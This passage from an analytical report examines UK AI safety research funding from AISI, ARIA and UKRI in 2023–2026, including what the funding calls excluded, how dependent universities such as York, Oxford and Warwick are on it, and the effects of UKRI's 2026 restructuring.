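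Peter Kyle answered that other parts of DSIT would deal with bias. Public funding for universities partly supports this. Responsible AI is the second-largest direction in the sorted totals, with £44 million compared with £27 million for alignment. Some of the responsible AI work explicitly addresses bias, including the Glasgow project on public audits of AI.

But nearly all of this money predates Kyle. UKRI launched Trustworthy Autonomous Systems in 2020 and Responsible AI UK in 2023. Responsible AI UK's latest round of grants, in January 2026, totalled no more than AISI could award to a single project under the Challenge Fund. UKRI lists "bias mitigation" among the research it will support under its new framework, but gives no funding figure.

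AISI's systemic grants were its only scheme that funded much research on social harms. They funded projects on workers' rights and skills, privacy and the use of AI in courts, among others. AISI chose most of a year's work in this area just before it changed its name, then never opened the second phase, which would have had £4.5 million. Critics of the renaming have a stronger case on social harms than on loss of control, because AISI replaced the money only for loss of control.

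The Alignment Project depended partly on companies and foreign governments, which were unlikely to have given the same money for research on discrimination in British public services, so this was not a simple transfer from bias to alignment. A closer comparison is the £5 million Challenge Fund, which AISI paid for after the renaming and which covered societal resilience but not bias.

### What the funders ruled out

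The funding calls help to explain the totals. In its guidance for the systemic grants, the AI Security Institute excluded research on the models themselves. For example, a project to reduce AI-generated false information by retraining a model to answer more accurately was out of scope.

The AI Safety Institute said at the time that its own staff were already testing models, and that it wanted grants to extend its work to the rest of society. The first scheme therefore left out alignment because of a division of labour, which is poor evidence that AISI thought alignment unimportant. AISI did not apply this division very strictly either, since it funded Oxford's project on hard choices, which is about how an AI system should make decisions, and an Edinburgh project on "understanding and improving" the behaviour of AI agents.

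The Alignment Project had few limits on subject. UK AISI told applicants it would accept research on software and hardware security, or on data privacy, if it was linked to "AI safety and security risks". It also welcomed work on governance and international relations that matched the project's priorities, though it would not fund lobbying. Some of the £27 million may therefore have gone to research that others would call security or policy. Nearly all the awards that winners have publicised are recognisable as alignment research, but they are a small sample.

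ARIA's current restriction to cybersecurity may be temporary. ARIA still lists energy, transport, medical devices and climate modelling as future uses of its tools, and it is considering another call for applications in 2027. Those subjects would count as assurance under the sorting rule, so a call covering them would do more to reduce security's share than to increase alignment's.

UKRI's framework rules nothing out, so UKRI is the most likely funder for research that the other funders' categories don't cover. Suppose a British group wants to find out whether training a language model to be more accurate also makes it less biased. AISI would have rejected the idea under the systemic grants because it changes the model, and the group would have struggled to fit it into the Challenge Fund because AISI no longer focuses on bias. ARIA has no programme for it. The Alignment Project might have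 considered it if the group could show a link to the risks of misaligned AI, but that scheme has closed. The group could still send the proposal to EPSRC, where it would compete with proposals from the rest of computer science.

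## How far do British AI safety groups now depend on this money?

Most of the university groups that won these awards existed before 2023 and could carry on without them. The junior researchers on the projects and some of the subjects they study depend on the money much more. By December 2026 most of ARIA's university grants had reached their agreed end dates. The research councils, the most likely alternative source of money, had spent the year reorganising their funding.

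### Measuring dependence

Suppose a university group has a professor and a lecturer employed by the university, and four postdoctoral researchers paid from grants. AISI funds two of the researchers, a research council funds one and a charity funds one, all at the same cost. AISI then provides half of the group's grant income and funds a third of its six posts. If only the two AISI-funded researchers work on AI safety, all of the group's safety research stops when their grant ends, although the group survives.

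Universities publish little that shows how far a real group is in this position. None of the six described below appears to have published its safety groups' income by funder for either 2022 or 2026. Awards are the best substitute, and they show which funders a group has drawn on, but not how much it spent in a given year, how it shared the money with partners, or how much of the block grant its department passed on. Researchers usually name their grants in their papers' acknowledgements, so comparing papers from 2022 and 2026 would be a useful check.

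Projects under the Challenge Fund presumably depend entirely on their grants, because the AI Security Institute asked for research that would not happen otherwise. But the groups running them may have plenty of other work.

### Six universities compared

The table leaves out general AI awards, except for the two fundamental AI labs. The last column uses the end dates that ARIA originally agreed.

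| University | Safety funding on record by 2022 | Main awards since 2023 | Still running in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | Charity programme from 2017; about £4 million for work on autonomous systems | Charity-backed centre; SAINTS doctoral centre; £0.8 million from ARIA | The centre and SAINTS |
| King's College London | Doctoral centre with Imperial; share of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems hub | £5 million of Responsible AI UK; two small AISI grants | Responsible AI UK |
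| Oxford | Not published | £2.9 million from ARIA; three small AISI grants; leadership of BOLD | One ARIA grant of £87,889; BOLD |
| Edinburgh | £3 million for research on governing autonomous systems | £0.5 million from ARIA; two small AISI grants | One ARIA grant of £283,061; share of SOFAIR |
| Warwick | Not published | £1.15 million from ARIA; about £18,000 from Responsible AI UK | Possibly the Responsible AI UK project |
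| Cambridge | Not published | One small AISI grant, shared; a short ARIA project | Share of SOFAIR |

York has the longest record of the six, and a charity, Lloyd's Register Foundation, pays for much of its work. In 2017 the University of York announced a £12 million programme with the foundation on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, led by the software safety engineer John McDermid. In 2024 the partners opened a £10 million successor, which the university's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* describes as able to test systems on site. The foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists its grant as £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. That is less than the £22 million announced, perhaps because the announcements included contributions from the university or other partners.

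The York group was well established before the government took an interest in AI safety. In 2021 it published a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, and it later built tools to help developers write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to the news archive of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, York won more than £3 million from Trustworthy Autonomous Systems in 2020 and almost £300,000 in 2022. In 2021 it also won £700,000 to work out who is responsible when a driverless car or medical system causes harm. The archive does not name the funder of that award, but the subject and amount fit UKRI's call on responsibility.

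With ARIA's £0.8 million, these awards come to about £4.8 million, a quarter of the total including the foundation's grant. If SAINTS received the average award for its round, the public share rises to about half. If the public money stopped, York would lose most of its new PhD students, but the centre would still have its charity funding until 2028. ARIA also funded work that York was already doing. Radu Calinescu, who leads York's ARIA theory project, had won funding for a verification and assurance project in 2019.

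King's College London comes closest to relying entirely on public money. All of its recorded safety funding is public, and nearly all of it comes from the research councils. Its two AISI grants were worth at most £400,000, which is under 4% of a total that also includes £5 million from Responsible AI UK and the doctoral centre it shares with Imperial, counted at the average award for such centres. But this reliance dates back to 2019 and 2020. King's has no centre with safety in its name among the 12 that UKRI has since funded in the second round, so its supply of new safety PhD students is less secure than York's.

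ARIA's funding for Oxford's two pilots stopped, and neither has an extension on record. One, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, used probability models and a verification toolset called PRISM to check AI systems that run business processes, according to the University of Oxford. The other, Thomas Morstyn's SAGEflex, was developing safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates electric cars and home batteries.

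Both pilots were due to end in May 2026. A month later ministers announced the BOLD Lab, directed by Jakob Foerster, Morstyn's partner on SAGEflex. Foerster moved from an ARIA award of at most £769,154 to a lab that starts with about £8 million, shared with UCL and Imperial. His group has more money than before, but the new money is for open-ended learning rather than safety guarantees for power grids. Morstyn's group also still exists, but it is unclear whether anyone is now paying it to continue the safety work.

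Edinburgh has won money from all three funders, in amounts too small and scattered for any one to be essential. Its AISI grants went to two separate teams, and Ohad Kammar led the ARIA theory project. Its largest safety award came from UKRI in 2020, for governance.

ARIA provided about 98% of Warwick's safety money in the table, almost all through one award for Markus Brill's research on collective decisions, which was due to end in September 2026. Warwick's other award could not keep Brill's researchers employed, because it went to the university's manufacturing group for a project on using AI online safely and fairly, according to the University of Warwick's *Supporting the UK’s mission for advanced research in responsible AI* (2026). Brill works in social choice theory, a field much older than AI safety, and can seek funding for it elsewhere.

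Cambridge has won too little from these streams to rely on them. A safety group there could not have applied alone for the fundamental AI lab, because EPSRC allowed each university only one bid, according to C2D3's *Coordinated call*. Cambridge therefore gave its researchers until 11 March to propose ideas for a single joint application.

### How many posts the money paid for

ARIA's register can be used to roughly estimate how many posts its awards fund. If each of its 26 university awards were spent evenly from the month of signing to the agreed end date, and one postdoctoral researcher cost £10,000 a month, the awards would have paid for about 70 researchers at 13 universities in July 2025. In December 2026 they would pay for about 14 researchers, including those covered by the extra money ARIA gave Birmingham. Manchester's seed grant is due to end that month.

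The real numbers were lower in both months, because the awards also pay for professors' time, computing and travel. The fall may also be less steep than it looks, because UCL's enlarged grant may belong to the programme and the estimate leaves out anything ARIA signed in late 2025 or after June 2026, including any university awards under Scaling Trust or the cybersecurity call. But universities would need about 55 new posts from those sources to return to the July 2025 level.

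The timing made this harder because eight of the grants, together worth £5.1 million, were due to end between April and September 2026. They included Warwick's, two of Birmingham's and Oxford's that had no recorded extension, and the pilots at Exeter and York. AISI's 17 university-led systemic projects, which could have paid for roughly one researcher each, should also have finished by that summer.

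The sums are small for a university as a whole. ARIA and AISI have awarded British universities an estimated £17.2 million, less than 1% of what the research councils awarded to English universities in 2021–22 alone. If the funding ended, the loss would fall on people such as the two research associates Oxford named on its business process project, because contracts like theirs usually depend on grants.

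### Old groups and new projects

The ARIA and AISI calls produced project teams, such as Southampton's PRIV-LOC, which brought together researchers from three universities for a year. None of the six universities appears to have set up a lasting safety group just to answer one of these calls. UKRI funded the largest new bodies, but one of these, BOLD, began by merging five existing groups. SAINTS is a better example of new capacity because it trains students who might not otherwise have entered the field.

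The calls may have had more effect outside universities. ARIA lists the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, Topos Research UK and two independent researchers among its theory teams. Organisations like these have no undergraduate fees or block grant, so losing one award can threaten their survival. ARIA's lists do not include enough about either organisation's income to show whether ARIA is its main funder.

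Twenty-three British universities have led an ARIA project or one of AISI's systemic projects. At least 11 of them have also drawn on a second funder, if shares in the research councils' safety programmes count:

- Edinburgh and Glasgow have had money from all three.
- Oxford has led projects for ARIA and AISI.
- Bristol, Warwick and York combine ARIA with the councils.
- Imperial, King's, Nottingham, Queen Mary and Southampton combine AISI with the councils.

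UCL and Sussex would also count as having all three funders if partners were included as well as leaders. Southampton would too if it received a share of the funding for the ARIA project it runs with Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde.

This spread protects universities better than it protects researchers. No project leader on the AI Security Institute's list of systemic grants also leads one of ARIA's theory projects or Oxford's two pilots. Most researchers with two awards got both from the same funder. Yoshida had an ARIA theory project as well as her pilot, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham worked on theory and on privacy for the same programme. When ARIA changed direction, it put both awards at risk for each of them.

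### Money and people outside the universities

Companies, non-profits and public laboratories also receive money that universities might have won. Three of AISI's 20 systemic projects went to the Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive and Newton's Tree. HASH's extra £5.7 million from ARIA in 2026 was about twice the total Oxford had won from the agency. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reports that the government put £10.5 million into the centre, at the National Physical Laboratory, in January 2026. That is almost as much as ARIA's 26 university awards combined. The centre will develop tools for identifying and reducing AI risks, which is close to York's work, so it could become a partner or a rival to York.

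Some of the money goes abroad. DSIT is paying for five researchers in Tübingen, more than a single small AISI grant could support in Britain.

The AI Security Institute may affect universities more as an employer than as a funder. It says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from the University of Oxford. That is more than the roughly 70 researchers ARIA's university grants could have supported at their peak.

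People can work for the government and a university at the same time, as Yarin Gal did when he directed the taskforce's research while keeping his Oxford post. But AISI does not publish how many of its staff came from universities, how many are on secondment or how many go back, so the net effect on universities is unknown. AISI is an obvious next employer for a postdoctoral researcher whose grant is about to end. A researcher who moves there stays in the field, but the university loses the person who knew how the experiments worked.

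### UKRI's changes in 2026

A group whose ARIA or AISI grant ended in 2026 would normally have turned to EPSRC. But by early that year EPSRC, the Medical Research Council and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council had each suspended several of their main funding routes, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI chief blames leaks as cuts ‘not well communicated’*. UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs that the medical council's freeze would end in early summer and the biological council's within weeks, but the article gives no date for EPSRC.

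The pauses followed UKRI's decision in December 2025 to direct more money to the government's priority areas of the economy. In an open letter in February, Chapman said ministers had told UKRI to "focus and do fewer things better". The £162 million of savings that received the most attention fall on the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which runs large laboratories and funds few of the safety projects described so far.

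Chapman also said that UKRI would replace separate council programmes in fields such as AI with a single one, according to Times Higher Education's *More ‘tough decisions’ on science spending to come*. UKRI expects to complete the change by the start of 2027–28. A single programme could suit projects that fall between disciplines, such as a study of AI in courts, which would no longer have to be mainly computer science to interest EPSRC or mainly ethics to interest the arts council. But if the people running it have little interest in safety, researchers will have no other council's AI programme to apply to.

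From October 2026 UKRI is also putting more of its money for government priorities into larger, longer investments, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*. If it had £30 million for trustworthy AI, thirty grants of £1 million could support a group in most of the 23 universities. Three grants of £10 million would give the winners years of security, but everyone else would have to join as a partner or go without. Oxford, UCL and King's have led or shared awards of that size, while Coventry and Ulster would probably have to wait for others to invite them as partners.

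Two of UKRI's other changes could make it harder for proposals on unfamiliar subjects to reach reviewers. UKRI will ask universities to limit the number of bids for some popular calls, much as EPSRC did for the fundamental AI lab, and will test letting its own staff reject weak proposals before review. An official who has never seen a proposal on debate between AI systems, for example, could mistake it for philosophy. UKRI will also try scoring proposals on strategic aims as well as excellence, which should help research on assurance more than research on alignment, given the emphasis of its AI framework.

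The government has responded that researchers will have more money overall. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told a House of Lords committee in March that responsive-mode funding would rise from £737 million in 2025–26 to £866 million by 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *Anxiety ‘understandable’ but science money ‘is there’*. That is an increase of 17.5%, or about 6.5% after inflation if prices rise by the 2.48% a year that UKRI allows for. The increase could help an alignment theorist whose work fits no programme. But the money covers every subject and will grow gradually, whereas the contracts on ARIA's pilots ended within a few weeks of one another.

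Groups that work on AI and the public face a further loss, because Research England is ending three funds, two of which help universities involve the public in research and advise policymakers. Responsible AI UK does both kinds of work. The three funds paid out a combined average of £65 million a year. Their replacement is worth up to £9 million over three years, mainly for cooperation between universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Research England to close schemes in overhaul of targeted funding*. Safety groups probably received little of the £65 million, but no breakdown by subject is available.

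### The case for short awards

Funders can reply that short awards are meant to start new work, which other money should support once it has shown promise. AISI called its systemic awards seed grants for this reason. Research England gives a similar explanation for closing its three funds, which it set up for a limited time to build capacity.

There is some evidence that this can work. RAi UK's estimate of the follow-on money its work has attracted comes to about 18p for each pound it had put into projects by January 2026. The figure will probably grow, since many projects finished only recently or are still running. It does not separate out money the groups would have won anyway.

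York is a better test because its record is longer. Its charity-funded programme began in 2017, research council grants for autonomous systems followed from 2020, and UKRI chose it for a doctoral centre in 2023. The early money seems to have helped York attract more. But Lloyd's Register Foundation committed funding for over a decade, which gave McDermid's group time to develop methods, publish them and persuade regulators to use them. A group with a 12-month AISI grant had to look for its next funder almost as soon as it had hired someone.

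Projects that start on seed funding also need money for the next stage, and none of the follow-on rounds that AISI and ARIA had planned appears to have opened. EPSRC suspended funding routes for part of 2026, which removed another option. If the academic grant programmes that AISI still expects to run and ARIA's forecast 48-month call open in time, some of the people who left when their grants ended may still be close enough to the field to return.
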